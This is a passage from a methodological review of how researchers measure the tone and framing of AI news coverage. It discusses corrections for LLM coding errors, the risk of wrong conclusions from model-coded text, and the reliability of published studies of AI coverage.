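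In practice, the researcher has only estimates of recall and specificity from a test set. In the earlier example of a test set with 50 risk articles, recall could be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.89. As recall rises across that range, the corrected share for the later year falls from 37 to 27 percent, even if the specificity is exactly right. An interval for the corrected share has to include this uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does so by drawing new values for recall and specificity each time it resamples the data.

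The correction is least reliable for rare categories. If 1 percent of articles discuss catastrophic risk, this machine will mark 10.7 percent, nearly all of them false alarms. With the true specificity of 0.90, the formula recovers the 1 percent. With a test-set estimate of 0.91, it gives 2.4 percent, and with 0.89 it gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar, sets such negative results to zero. It estimates GPT-5.4's specificity at 0.968 from three mistakes in 94 test pairs, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 1 to 9 percent.

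A low J makes estimates unreliable even for common categories, because dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the inputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting J with its interval and treating all estimates cautiously if J is low.

The most serious mistake is to correct groups with the same pair of error rates when their rates differ. If the researcher corrects the tabloid with the first outlet's specificity, the tabloid's share becomes (0.32 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70 = 0.31, and the false gap grows from 8 points to 11. In Yue and Vance's data, the same correction more than doubled the false rise in toxicity, from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level. Fiedler found that using shared error rates could reverse a comparison. On biology questions, one LLM grader had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's, and shared error rates produced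 a confident estimate with the wrong sign.

### Wrong conclusions in 37 coding tasks

*Large Language Model Hacking*, by Joachim Baumann and colleagues, measures how often coding errors change a study's conclusion. The title refers to "p-hacking", which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. The team had 18 LLMs redo 37 coding tasks from 21 collections of texts that people had already coded, using five to seven prompts per task.

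They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One was that Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with the human codes and with the LLM codes. They counted the LLM-based conclusion as wrong if the LLM codes showed a significant difference where the human codes showed none, showed none where the human codes showed one, or showed one in the opposite direction.

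| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B | Random codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a difference when the human codes showed none | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Missed a difference that the human codes showed | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Found a difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The overall risk is the average of the first row and the sum of the next two rows. It was about 31 percent for the best models and about 50 percent for the smallest. The better model in the table had a lower risk because it missed and reversed fewer real differences, but it was no less likely to report a false one. Errors that were the same in both groups would rarely produce a false difference, so the 26 percent rate suggests that the LLMs' errors often varied between the groups. Some differences counted as false may also be real ones that the human codes narrowly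 failed to show.

The risk of reaching a wrong conclusion from model-coded text ranged from 5 percent for detecting humor to over 65 percent for some models on ideology, factual accuracy and frames. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt led to the wrong conclusion half the time even with a weighted F1 of 0.93. When a real difference was detected with GPT-4o's labels, the estimate of its size was off by 41 percent on average.

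The study also shows how easily a researcher could cheat. For 94.4 percent of the hypotheses on which the human codes showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Having 90 or more combinations to choose from makes a high figure likely, but it was still 69.7 percent with only the seven best models. Readers of the finished paper could not tell that the researcher had picked the combination for its result. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report the results of all of them.

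The benchmark overstates some of the risk. It treats a human result just short of significance as "no difference", so an LLM result just past the threshold counts as an error even though the two are nearly identical. The false-positive rate was close to 70 percent for these borderline cases. But errors remained common when the human result was far from the threshold, so borderline cases explain only part of the problem.

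Baumann and colleagues found no relationship between how well the human coders agreed and how often the LLM led to a wrong conclusion. But they had removed many texts on which the coders disagreed, so alpha was exactly 1 for most tasks where it was known. With so little variation, the test was very unlikely to find a relationship. The results do show that an LLM's errors can lead to wrong conclusions even when human coders agree perfectly on the remaining texts.

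All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier. Tests of newer models cover far fewer tasks but show that the problem persists. Yue and Vance found that in 70 to 100 percent of samples of 10,000 to 100,000 comments, the codes from Claude Haiku 5.5 and from the crowd led to different conclusions about whether toxicity rose, fell or did neither. When they made seven LLMs mark the same number of comments as the crowd did, the two Claude models agreed most closely with the crowd but distorted the trend most.

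### Adding a random human-coded sample

A researcher can correct for errors that differ between groups by having people code a random sample from each one. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) propose in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replaces each machine code with a corrected value:

corrected value = predicted code + (R ÷ π) × (human code − predicted code)

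R is 1 if a person coded the article and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the researcher selected it for human coding. For an article that nobody coded, the corrected value is the machine's prediction. For an article that a person coded, the formula adds the machine's error to the prediction, scaled up to represent the articles that nobody coded.

Suppose the researcher selects 250 of the 5,000 articles from each outlet in the earlier example, so π is 0.05 and each selected article represents 20 articles. The simplest prediction is the machine's own code. If the machine codes an article 0 and a person codes it 1, its corrected value is 0 + 20 × (1 − 0) = 20. If the machine codes it 1 and a person codes it 0, the value is 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19. These values make no sense for a single article, but their average is correct across many samples.

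| | First outlet | Second outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Articles the machine marked "risk" | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Risk articles it missed in the sample | 10 | 10 |
| False alarms in the sample | 20 | 40 |
| Corrected total | 1,200 + 200 − 400 = 1,000 | 1,600 + 200 − 800 = 1,000 |
| Corrected share | 20% | 20% |

The correction removes the false gap. A real sample would not match the true error rates exactly, so the two shares would still differ somewhat by chance. The researcher can then use the corrected values instead of the codes in a regression.

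The method works however biased the machine is, as long as the researcher knows π and every article has some chance of selection. A convenience sample of previously coded articles doesn't meet these conditions. Egami and colleagues also train a second model on the hand-coded articles to estimate how reliable the machine's code is, and use the second model's output as the prediction. To avoid overfitting, they never use this model to predict an article it was trained on.

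In one simulation, codes from a machine coder with 90 percent accuracy led to 95 percent confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40 percent of the time. Correcting for the coding errors solved this. In the same study, an LLM coded 500 texts for misinformation and got 78 percent of them right. Its estimate of how common misinformation was in those texts was off by 9 points, and adding 100 human codes removed almost all of that bias.

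Prediction-powered inference is closely related but starts from the human codes. In the version that Fiedler describes, the formula for a share is:

corrected share = human share in the sample + λ × (machine share in the corpus − machine share in the sample)

If human coders mark 31 percent of the sample as risk articles, and the machine marks 33 percent of the sample but only 31 percent of the whole corpus, the sample probably contains too many risk articles. With λ at 1, the corrected share is the machine's share for the corpus plus the difference between the human and machine shares for the sample, or 31 + (31 − 33) = 29 percent. If the machine is inaccurate, the method sets λ closer to 0 to give the human codes more weight.

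Misclassification models instead describe the errors explicitly. TeBlunthuis and colleagues use the hand-coded sample to estimate how the machine's code depends on the human code and on other variables, such as the outlet, and fit this error model together with the main regression. For an article with no human code, the calculation includes both possible codes, each weighted by its probability. Unlike design-based supervised learning, which corrects a machine-coded outcome, this method also works when the machine codes an explanatory variable, such as whether an article uses a risk frame in a study of how often people share articles.

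TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared their method with three others, using simulated classifiers that were only 72 to 74 percent accurate. Theirs was the only one that recovered the true value in all four scenarios. When the errors depended on the outcome, the uncorrected estimate had the wrong sign. But the method requires a correct error model. If a classifier makes more mistakes on tabloids and the researcher leaves the outlet out of that model, the correction will not account for the difference.

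Few researchers correct their results for coding errors. Of the 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed, 85 percent reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one made such a correction.

### The cost in missed effects

A corrected estimate is usually much less precise than an uncorrected one. In the example with two outlets, the uncorrected gap of 8 points has a margin of error of about 1.8 points. Using only the 250 human codes per outlet gives a margin of about 7 points, and combining them with the machine codes as efficiently as possible reduces it only to about 5.7. If the second outlet really had 5 points more risk coverage, the corrected analysis would detect the difference less than 40 percent of the time.

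Baumann and colleagues also found that correcting for LLM coding errors reduces false findings but misses more real ones. When they combined human codes with uncorrected LLM codes, they found differences for 30 to 38 percent of the hypotheses where none existed. Design-based supervised learning reduced this rate considerably. A related method, in which people code the texts the LLM is most likely to get wrong, reduced it to about the expected 5 percent with as few as 100 human codes. But the corrections missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than the uncorrected combination did.

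Using 1,000 human codes and no LLM gave the lowest overall risk, about 20 percent. The test probably favored this option because the benchmark was the result from all the human codes, and the 1,000 could make up as much as 70 percent of them. The human-only analysis therefore often shared much of its data with the benchmark. In Egami and colleagues' tests, which used 10,000 congressional bills, adding corrected machine codes reduced the typical error by 14 percent compared with human codes alone, and by 31 percent when the prompt included examples. Machine codes probably add more when the corpus is much larger than the hand-coded sample.

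It therefore makes sense to code a random sample by hand first, as TeBlunthuis and colleagues advise. If that sample is enough to answer the research question, the researcher doesn't need an automated classifier. Otherwise, the researcher can use the same codes to test a classifier and correct its errors.

Choosing the sample well also helps. Yue and Vance sampled influential and hard-to-predict comments more often, with known probabilities. Their intervals were about a quarter narrower than those from design-based supervised learning, and 1,000 human codes were enough to rule out Haiku's false rise. In a study of AI news, the researcher could select more articles from the smaller outlet or the earlier years and set π accordingly.

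### When the human codes are wrong

All these corrections assume the human codes are correct, but human mistakes distort results in the same way. Suppose human coders find 92 percent of risk articles and wrongly mark 2 percent of the others. If the true share rises from 10 to 30 percent, they will report a rise from 11 to 29 percent. Two such coders with independent errors would reach an alpha of about 0.81 over both years, which meets Krippendorff's standard. Correcting a machine with their codes would produce the same 11 and 29 percent instead of the true shares.

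This shrinkage is small, but it can be much larger when each text has only one coder. Yue and Vance measured how much more likely a reply was to be toxic if it answered a toxic comment. When they coded each comment by the majority vote of its crowd workers, such a reply was 2.39 times as likely to be toxic. When they used only one worker per comment, the figure for the same comments fell to 1.63.

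Human coding errors are more serious when they differ between groups, because using human codes to correct machine codes will copy those errors into the result. If coders are more alert to danger in tabloids than in business newspapers, the corrected codes will show a gap between the two even if none exists. Hiding the outlet's name from the coders reduces this risk. Statistical models can allow for human and machine errors together, but TeBlunthuis and colleagues warn that these models are much more complex and need further assumptions, since nobody observes the true codes.

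### When a text has no single correct code

For some articles, the trouble is that two codes are equally defensible. Nakamura and colleagues propose ambiguity-aware bounds for this situation. Instead of choosing a code for each ambiguous article, the researcher calculates the lowest and highest results that the defensible codes allow. For a share, this means counting none of the ambiguous articles and then all of them:

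lower bound = clear "yes" articles ÷ all articles

upper bound = (clear "yes" articles + ambiguous articles) ÷ all articles

If 18 percent of articles in one year clearly contain a risk frame and another 6 percent are ambiguous, the share with that frame is between 18 and 24 percent. If the figures for a later year are 22 and 8 percent, the share is between 22 and 30 percent. The change could therefore be anything from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 12.

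Researchers can estimate how many articles are ambiguous without having people read the whole corpus. Several LLMs code every article, and the researcher provisionally counts those on which they disagree as ambiguous. People then read a random sample, and the researcher uses their judgments to adjust the count, with a correction like the one in design-based supervised learning. Suppose the LLMs disagree on 800 of 10,000 articles, and people read 500, including 40 of the 800. They judge 30 of those 40 ambiguous, along with 5 of the other 460. Each article they read represents 20, so the researcher subtracts 200 for the 10 articles wrongly counted as ambiguous and adds 100 for the 5 that the LLMs missed, which gives an estimate of 700.

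Nakamura and colleagues tested the method on a study of which countries present climate change as a security issue in United Nations speeches. The study's definition requires a passage to describe an existential threat and suggest that the matter belongs to the Security Council. One speaker called climate change a "grave threat to humankind's survival" without mentioning security institutions, so readers could reasonably disagree about how to code the passage. Reviewers judged 24 of 200 passages ambiguous. The uncorrected LLM codes and design-based supervised learning both gave fairly precise estimates of the differences between countries, but the method's bounds were so wide that even the direction of a difference could change.

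An alternative is to pick one coder's answer at random for each text, repeat the analysis many times and combine the results. Nakamura and colleagues object that this weights each reading by how many coders happened to choose it. Such weighting is reasonable if one answer is correct and the coders were unsure which, but not if several answers are correct.

The bounds can be too pessimistic, however. In the two-year example, the fall of 2 points requires counting every ambiguous article in the earlier year as a risk article and none in the later year. Coders using a single codebook would rarely do that unless the ambiguous articles differed in kind between the two years. The share of risk articles rises from 18 to 22 percent under a narrow rule that excludes ambiguous articles, and from 24 to 30 percent under a broad rule that includes them. Researchers can report both results alongside the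 bounds to show that the rise doesn't depend on which rule they choose.

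## What studies of AI coverage have measured

Researchers disagree about the tone of AI news. *The coverage of AI in the news media* (Sanguinetti, 2025) reviewed 55 studies, most of which described the coverage as positive but more critical as the technology spread. Studies of coverage after ChatGPT's release had mixed results.

Three of the best-known studies used different methods. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, paid crowd workers to rate paragraphs from the New York Times. Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022), in *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?*, read articles to identify frames and used a topic model to find the articles' subjects. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, used a program that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes. The table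 compares these studies with four others.

| Study | Corpus | Period | Unit | Coder | Reliability reported | Validation reported | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | Over 8,000 paragraphs from the New York Times | 1986–2016 | Paragraph | Three crowd workers for each | 70% agreement on optimism or pessimism | Check of one concern; classifier precision of 0.8 on 100 Reddit posts | Two to three times as many optimistic as pessimistic articles, but growing fear of losing control |
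| Chuan and colleagues | 399 articles from five US newspapers | 2009–2018 | Article | Three graduate students | Average of 0.8 on 40 articles | Not applicable (hand coding) | Benefits slightly more common than risks; more attention to ethics |
| Cools and colleagues | 10,089 articles from two US newspapers, 1,039 of them read | 1985–2020 | Article | People for frames, topic model for subjects | None | None for frames | Optimistic overall, dystopian until the late 1990s |
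| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 articles from 18 free news sites | May 2022 to May 2023 | Sentence | Program; two people for 400 sentences | Over 75% agreement | No precision or recall for the program | More talk of danger after ChatGPT |
| Zai and colleagues | 2,594 articles from eight newspapers in four countries | November 2020 to November 2022 | Frame within an article | Eleven people; topic model | 0.70 for frames | Machine totals compared with hand totals | Mostly favorable by hand, less so by machine |
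| *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* | 12,385 articles from six countries | January 2022 to October 2024 | Summary of one harm | GPT-4o | None | Macro-F1 of 0.82 and 0.90, on 300 items each | Countries and political camps stress different risks |
| Piper and Pearman | 8,924 articles from four regions | January 2022 to September 2024 | Article | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Overlap of 0.32 to 0.40 between the models' keyword rankings | People rated the relevance of keywords for 100 articles | North American coverage the most cautionary |

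### How far to trust the codes

None of these papers gives Krippendorff's alpha in its main text, and the agreement they do report is weaker than it looks. Fast and Horvitz report that 70 percent of workers agreed when distinguishing optimistic from pessimistic coverage. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, so workers labeling at random in those proportions would have agreed 56 to 63 percent of the time. If 70 percent is the share of label pairs that matched, alpha was about 0.2 to 0.33.

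The finding that optimistic coverage outnumbers pessimistic coverage probably holds. Averaging three ratings reduces random errors, and any that remain would make the two groups look closer in size, so the true gap may be larger than reported. But if the workers shared a tendency to read technology news as more optimistic than it was, averaging would not remove that bias.

The figures for specific fears are less certain. Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph as expressing a fear if at least one of three workers marked it. They tested this rule on military uses of AI by rereading every marked paragraph. One vote gave a precision of 0.81, while requiring two votes raised precision to 1.00 but found only 59 percent of the true cases. The recall of 1.00 for one vote is true by definition because nobody reread the paragraphs without votes. These figures imply that about half of the marked paragraphs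 had only one vote.

This lenient rule matters most for rare categories. The thirty years contain only 231 mentions of losing control of AI, and one marked paragraph is enough to put an article in that group. The more paragraphs an article has on AI, the greater the chance that one is marked by mistake. The reported share of AI articles expressing this fear has more than tripled since the 1980s, but if articles came to discuss AI at greater length, some of that growth would come from these mistakes.

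Chuan and colleagues measured intercoder reliability with Perreault and Leigh's formula, which is the square root of the coefficient S. Their average of 0.8 therefore corresponds to an S of 0.64, or 82 percent agreement on a yes-or-no variable. At that level of agreement, alpha would also be about 0.64 for a variable that applies to half the articles, but about 0 for a type of risk found in one article in ten. The paper reports only the average, so readers cannot tell which variables were weak.

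The counts contain errors too. Chuan and colleagues report finding 2,485 articles, but their figures for the five newspapers add up to 2,211. The difference of 274 equals the number of articles from the Los Angeles Times, so they may have counted that newspaper twice. They also report that 211 articles mentioned a benefit and 190 a risk, but their breakdown of 96 articles with benefits only, 89 with risks only, 99 with both and 115 with neither gives totals of 195 and 188. This reduces the lead of benefits over risks from 21 articles to seven, which a different random sample could easily have reversed.

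Their finding about ethics is better supported. The share of articles that discussed ethics rose from 8.1 percent (10 of 123) in 2017 to 26.8 percent (38 of 142) in 2018. Sampling error alone is very unlikely to produce a rise that large.

Zai and colleagues trained eleven coders in several rounds and tested them on 110 articles, the most thorough test in the table. They reported a Brennan and Prediger's kappa of 0.70. This coefficient is the same as S, so alpha would probably be a little lower.

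The two figures for GPT-4o in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* look stronger, but they compare the model with labels whose reliability the paper does not report. The model also seems to have missed many articles that described an effect of AI. People found an effect in 77 percent of 300 random articles, while GPT-4o found one in only 67 percent of the full collection, a larger gap than sampling error would explain. If the model missed a larger share of these articles in some countries than in others, the comparison between countries would be less accurate.

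### Why some studies find optimism and others alarm

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers turn codes into an overall judgment of coverage. Chuan and colleagues' breakdown supports three different conclusions. The coverage sounds alarming when described by the 47 percent of articles that mention a risk, but not when described by the 22 percent that mention risks without benefits. It sounds mildly optimistic when the comparison is between articles with only benefits and the slightly smaller number with only risks. Fast and Horvitz made a similar choice when they classified articles as optimistic if their average rating was above 3 on a five-point scale, which counts an article at 3.3 the same as one at 5.

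The share of coverage rated positive can mislead on its own. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* reports that Carma, a media-monitoring company, judged 57 percent of AI coverage in 2025 to be positive. The other 43 percent could be almost all neutral or almost all hostile.

Frame lists also include judgments about whether coverage is positive or negative. Cools and colleagues class the frame "Shortcoming", in which the technology fails to do what people expect, as dystopian. They class "Public accountability", in which people are responsible for how the technology develops, as positive. Zai and colleagues treat reports of AI's flaws and calls for regulation as having no clear position. An article about a translation program that makes mistakes would therefore be coded as dystopian in the first study but as having no clear position in the second.

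This difference in coding affects the results. Cools and colleagues name "Helping hand", "Shortcoming" and "Conflict" as the most prominent frames in the articles they studied. They classed the last two as dystopian, but Zai and colleagues would have counted both as neutral, which would make the newspapers look considerably more optimistic than Cools and colleagues found them.

Cools and colleagues disagree with Fast and Horvitz about how the New York Times covered AI in the late 1980s and 1990s. Fast and Horvitz found more optimism than pessimism throughout, while Cools and colleagues found a more dystopian picture until the end of the 1990s. Cools and colleagues also included the Washington Post and searched for "automation" as well as "artificial intelligence", which probably brought in more stories about lost jobs. Their different list of frames could explain the disagreement too. Because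 they report no reliability coefficient, we can't rule out that their readers judged older articles more harshly.

Zai and colleagues provide the best evidence that the choice of instrument alone can change the results, because they applied two instruments to the same collection of articles. Progress was the most common frame in both analyses, making up 35.5 percent of frames in the hand coding and 29.6 percent in the topic model. But the coders judged most articles with this frame to be favorable, while the automated analysis classified more of them as unfavorable than favorable. The same reversal occurred for the economic frame.

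The automated analysis used a topic model that also sorts words by sentiment. Two researchers matched each of its 100 topics to a frame from the topic's 15 most typical words, with good agreement (a kappa of 0.83). That agreement shows only that the word lists were easy to label. The model can't distinguish articles that present AI as the cause of disease, fraud or danger from those that present it as the remedy. A researcher using only the automated results would have reported that AI news was mainly critical, the opposite of what the hand coding showed.

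The choice of outlets also affects results. According to Ryazanov and colleagues, the New York Times was the dominant source in six of the most comprehensive earlier studies. It supplied about 60 to 67 percent of the articles that Chuan and colleagues sampled from, depending on which of their totals is right, while the New York Post supplied 14. A single reporter can also have a large effect, so a change in that reporter's interests could look like a change in the national mood. Ryazanov and colleagues note that Cade Metz wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles that Dennis Nguyen and Erik Hekman collected from four outlets over 11 years.

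The tone of coverage can also shift when reporters change whom they quote. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three leading American dailies, found a generally cautious tone that became more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. If newspapers interview more executives in one year and more critics in the next, tone will shift even if neither group changes its opinions.

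Some studies also choose articles on a subject that favors one result. *Contrasted media frames of AI during the COVID-19 pandemic* found American newspapers more optimistic than pessimistic and European ones more balanced, the opposite of what later regional comparisons would suggest. But it covered only 35 articles, all mentioning both AI and the pandemic, when reporters had good reason to write about AI as a medical tool. Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević's *AI in the Headlines* (2020) examined coverage of AI's ethical issues, which will naturally contain more criticism than AI news in general. According to Sanguinetti's summary, it found the coverage practical but still shallow, which is a judgment about depth rather than tone.

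These differences explain most of the disagreement over how positive the coverage is, and the studies' figures for this are hardly comparable. They explain much less of the trend. Using different instruments, Fast and Horvitz found growing fear of losing control, Chuan and colleagues found more attention to ethics, and Ryazanov and colleagues found more talk of danger. Coverage can stay mostly optimistic while specific worries grow. Later accounts often omit this distinction. For example, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review of 251 studies by Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), describes Fast and Horvitz's result as a shift from optimism to criticism, although Fast and Horvitz reported steady optimism.

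### What changed after ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues collected articles published from six months before ChatGPT's release to six months after. They left out subscription sites, including the New York Times and the Washington Post, to study news that most people can read. Their program labels "semantic frames", a linguist's term for the type of situation that a word evokes. "Warn", for example, evokes a situation with a speaker and a topic. These frames are much narrower than frames in Entman's sense, and the method is closer to a dictionary that takes account of grammar.

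The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. This is weak evidence that coverage became more alarming, because later articles also mentioned AI more often, 11.8 times on average compared with 8.8, which gave them more chances to contain an alarming sentence. If every article had the average number of mentions, and each mention was as likely as before to receive a danger label, the share would have risen to about 47 percent. This calculation exaggerates the effect because articles vary in length, but it shows that the additional mentions could account for much of the rise.

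The share of all labels that concerned danger is a better measure, and it rose by about a quarter, from 1.76 to 2.19 percent. Labels for warnings became about three times as common.

The strongest evidence comes from hand coding. Two people each coded 200 danger-related sentences from before the release and 200 from after it. One found that AI was the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the other found 31 and 67.5 percent. Their agreement was modest, at just over 75 percent on three categories, but their separate results show that the trend doesn't depend on whose codes are used. Hiding the period from the coders would have helped, though that is hard when many of the later sentences name ChatGPT.

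Vague threats account for part of the increase. Sentences about broad or unspecified dangers rose from 13 to 28 percent by the first coder's count and from 16 to 30.5 percent by the second's. Other sentences were about concrete new uses, such as cheating in exams and writing more convincing fraudulent emails.

The mix of outlets also changed. Only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles and 3.5 percent of those on MSN came from the first six months, and coverage on the five Indian sites grew roughly tenfold. If the sites that contributed mostly later articles write more dramatically about everything, the average would become more alarming even if no site changed its tone. Comparing each site's earlier and later articles would show whether this happened. The total number of articles is also uncertain, because Ryazanov and colleagues collected them through Google, which may favor recent results.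 In their abstract, they report that attention rose tenfold, but their monthly averages rose from 132 to 842 articles, a factor of 6.4.

The change in tone also seems to vary by newspaper. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. The study found fascination with systems like ChatGPT, but also more critical reporting than the usual complaints about hype suggest.

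### Does North American news worry more about AI?

One of the more consistent findings is that newspapers in the richer "global north" and the "global south" cover AI differently. Muhammad Ittefaq and colleagues compared newspapers in twelve countries in 2025. According to Sanguinetti, they found that northern newspapers were more negative and emphasized regulation, ethics and jobs, while southern newspapers more often presented AI as a solution, for example in health care. Freie Universität Berlin (2026) describes a study by Mota that also found a difference between north and south, using topic modeling and sentiment analysis on 6,829 articles from twelve newspapers. Both studies relied on automated methods of the kind that misjudged positions in Zai and colleagues' test, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

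*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* compares countries by the harms their outlets report. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6 percent of the South African articles and 25.1 percent of the Israeli ones. Because the collection includes only articles with at least one harm, these figures show which harms each country's press emphasizes but not how much of its AI coverage reports harm.

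The same categories can also combine opposite complaints. On right-leaning American sites, 36.1 percent of articles fell into the "discrimination and toxicity" category, compared with 24.9 percent on left-leaning ones. Right-leaning sites complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives, while left-leaning sites reported on mortgage software that disadvantaged people of color. The percentages alone would suggest that the right worries more about discrimination.

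Piper and Pearman used LLMs to identify the moral of each article. A model first stated the moral in one sentence, then chose one to three moral keywords based only on that sentence. A separate question had the model judge whether the story portrayed AI positively, negatively or neutrally. Piper and Pearman wrote eight versions of the prompts and, for each article, gave one version chosen at random to both GPT-4o and Gemini. They counted a moral as cautionary if any of its keywords was on a list of 13, including "risk", "privacy", "trust" and "security".

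North American AI articles had cautionary morals more often than articles from China, India and the Middle East, by 15.1 percentage points. The models rated 33.1 percent of North American AI articles as negative, compared with 12.8 to 14.7 percent in the other regions. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap in cautionary morals shrank to 5.0 points. They concluded that much of the caution reflects the generally negative tone of North American news. As support, they found that North American articles about other subjects were negative even more often, at 40.8 percent, compared with 14.9 to 24.5 percent elsewhere.

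The finding that North American coverage differs holds up fairly well, but the explanation for the difference is much less secure. The adjusted gap stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points whichever newspaper was left out, and it was positive for each model separately.

The first problem is that the adjustment compares two judgments by the same model about the same article. A model that treats a story as gloomy is likely to both rate it negative and find a cautionary moral in it. If the model found a cautionary moral in exactly the articles it rated negative, the adjustment would remove the whole gap, even if North American reporters were uniquely worried about AI. Random errors in the tone codes have the opposite effect and leave too much of the gap in place. Without human codes, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

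The second problem is that both printed versions of the tone question ask how the story portrays AI. Adjusting for a negative portrayal of AI removes part of the concern about AI that the study was meant to measure, so the drop from 15.1 to 5.0 points doesn't show that the concern comes from general negativity. That claim depends on the comparison articles, and the paper prints no other tone question for them. If the models were asked how a story about an airline portrayed AI, it is unclear what their answers mean. If they were asked something else, tone was measured differently in the two groups of articles.

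After the adjustment, the regression coefficient for the Middle East is −0.019, indistinguishable from zero, so only China and India still differ from North America. The abstract's statement that caution "uniquely" characterizes North American coverage is therefore true only before the adjustment.

The two models disagreed a good deal about what the morals were. Piper and Pearman compared the models' rankings of the most common keywords with a score that is 0 for lists with nothing in common and 1 for identical lists. The score was 0.32 for the top 10 keywords and 0.40 for the top 100, which they call low to moderate. It compares totals rather than individual articles, so it is not a reliability coefficient. The models could also choose different words from the same list, such as "risk" and "safety", and still agree that an article was cautionary.

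In the regression, Gemini with the first version of the prompt found a cautionary moral in about 65 percent of North American articles, and GPT-4o found one in about 48 percent. This 18-point difference between models was larger than the difference between regions. Both models coded every article, so the regional comparison isn't biased if each model is equally strict everywhere. But the share of cautionary articles depends on the model, and a study that used only one would have reported a different level of concern.

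Annotators rated the keywords for 100 articles without knowing which model had chosen them, and found 96 percent of GPT-4o's and 82 percent of Gemini's at least moderately relevant. Relevance is an easy standard to meet, though. For an article about hiring software, "fairness", "efficiency" and "innovation" might all be relevant, but the first would make the story cautionary and the other two would make it a story about innovation. The ratings therefore do not show which model's keywords were closer to those readers would have chosen. No one checked the tone codes against human judgment.

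The keyword list may also have a validity problem. It counts "security" and "trust" as cautionary, so it could misclassify an article that praises AI for strengthening national security or one about a bank that won its customers' trust. Such articles may be more common in some regions than in others.

A researcher could easily test part of this with Piper and Pearman's published data by adjusting GPT-4o's morals for Gemini's tone codes, and Gemini's morals for GPT-4o's tone codes. One model's misreading would then no longer affect both sides of the comparison. Models share many errors, so people would still have to code a sample, with separate groups coding tone and morals so that one person's misreading doesn't affect both. The sample would have to be large to detect a gap of only 5 points.

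### Posts on social media

There is much less evidence on posts about AI. Fast and Horvitz trained a classifier on their New York Times paragraphs to detect fear of losing control, then applied it to every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". The fear became more common on Reddit too, which they took as support for the trend they had found in the Times.

They checked the classifier on 100 hand-labeled posts and found a precision of 0.8, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.71 to 0.87. They did not report recall, but the classifier probably missed many relevant posts because it accepted only those it scored as at least 90 percent likely to express the fear. If it missed a larger share in the early years than in the later ones, some of the rise would be false.

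More recent studies have not shown how often a machine and independent human coders agree on the tone or frame of a post about AI. In Rowe and colleagues' 2026 study of Reddit posts about AI harms, people reviewed the language model's answers without first coding the posts independently, so the high pass rate is weaker evidence than agreement with independent codes would be. Deng and Ahmed, in *Perceptions and paradigms*, used qualitative hand coding to study how trending news on social media frames AI. Results from news articles are a poor substitute because posts are shorter, more sarcastic and harder to interpret out of context.

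### Do models judge news about AI fairly?

GPT-4o and Gemini were used to code AI news that frequently mentions their developers, OpenAI and Google. Their training might lead them to code stories about their developers, or about AI in general, more favorably. They might also code these stories more negatively if their developers trained them to emphasize the risks of AI.

None of the studies in the table tested whether models label coverage of some companies differently from others. Piper and Pearman acknowledge that their findings depend on the models' interpretations and call for more research on the biases that models may introduce. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* used GPT-4o to identify harms from AI, including harms from ChatGPT, but checked its labels only for overall accuracy, so a model that overlooked harms from one company's products could still score well.

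Piper and Pearman's data could be used to test whether a model favors its own maker without any new coding, because both of their models coded every article. GPT-4o generally rated AI coverage more favorably than Gemini did, so a researcher who compared them only on stories about OpenAI would mistake general leniency for favoritism. The researcher would have to compare the gap between the models on OpenAI stories with the gap on Google stories. Suppose GPT-4o rates 20 percent of the OpenAI stories negative and Gemini rates 30 percent, while the figures for the Google stories are 24 and 26 percent. The gap would be 10 points on OpenAI stories and 2 points on Google stories, which would suggest bias. It would not show which model was biased, since Gemini might be harsh on a competitor.

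A second test is to change the company's name in the same article and code the article again. If replacing "OpenAI" with an invented name makes GPT-4o's rating more negative, the name itself affected the rating. This works best for short articles that don't mention famous products or executives, because a model could recognize the company from such details.

Neither test can detect a bias that all models share, such as a tendency to take companies' promises about AI at face value. To detect one, the researcher needs people to code a random sample of AI articles and a sample of articles about another technology, such as gene editing. If the models differ from people in the same direction much more often on AI than on gene editing, the subject is affecting the codes. The human coders should include people with different views of AI, because a panel of enthusiasts would make a fair model look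 biased against AI.
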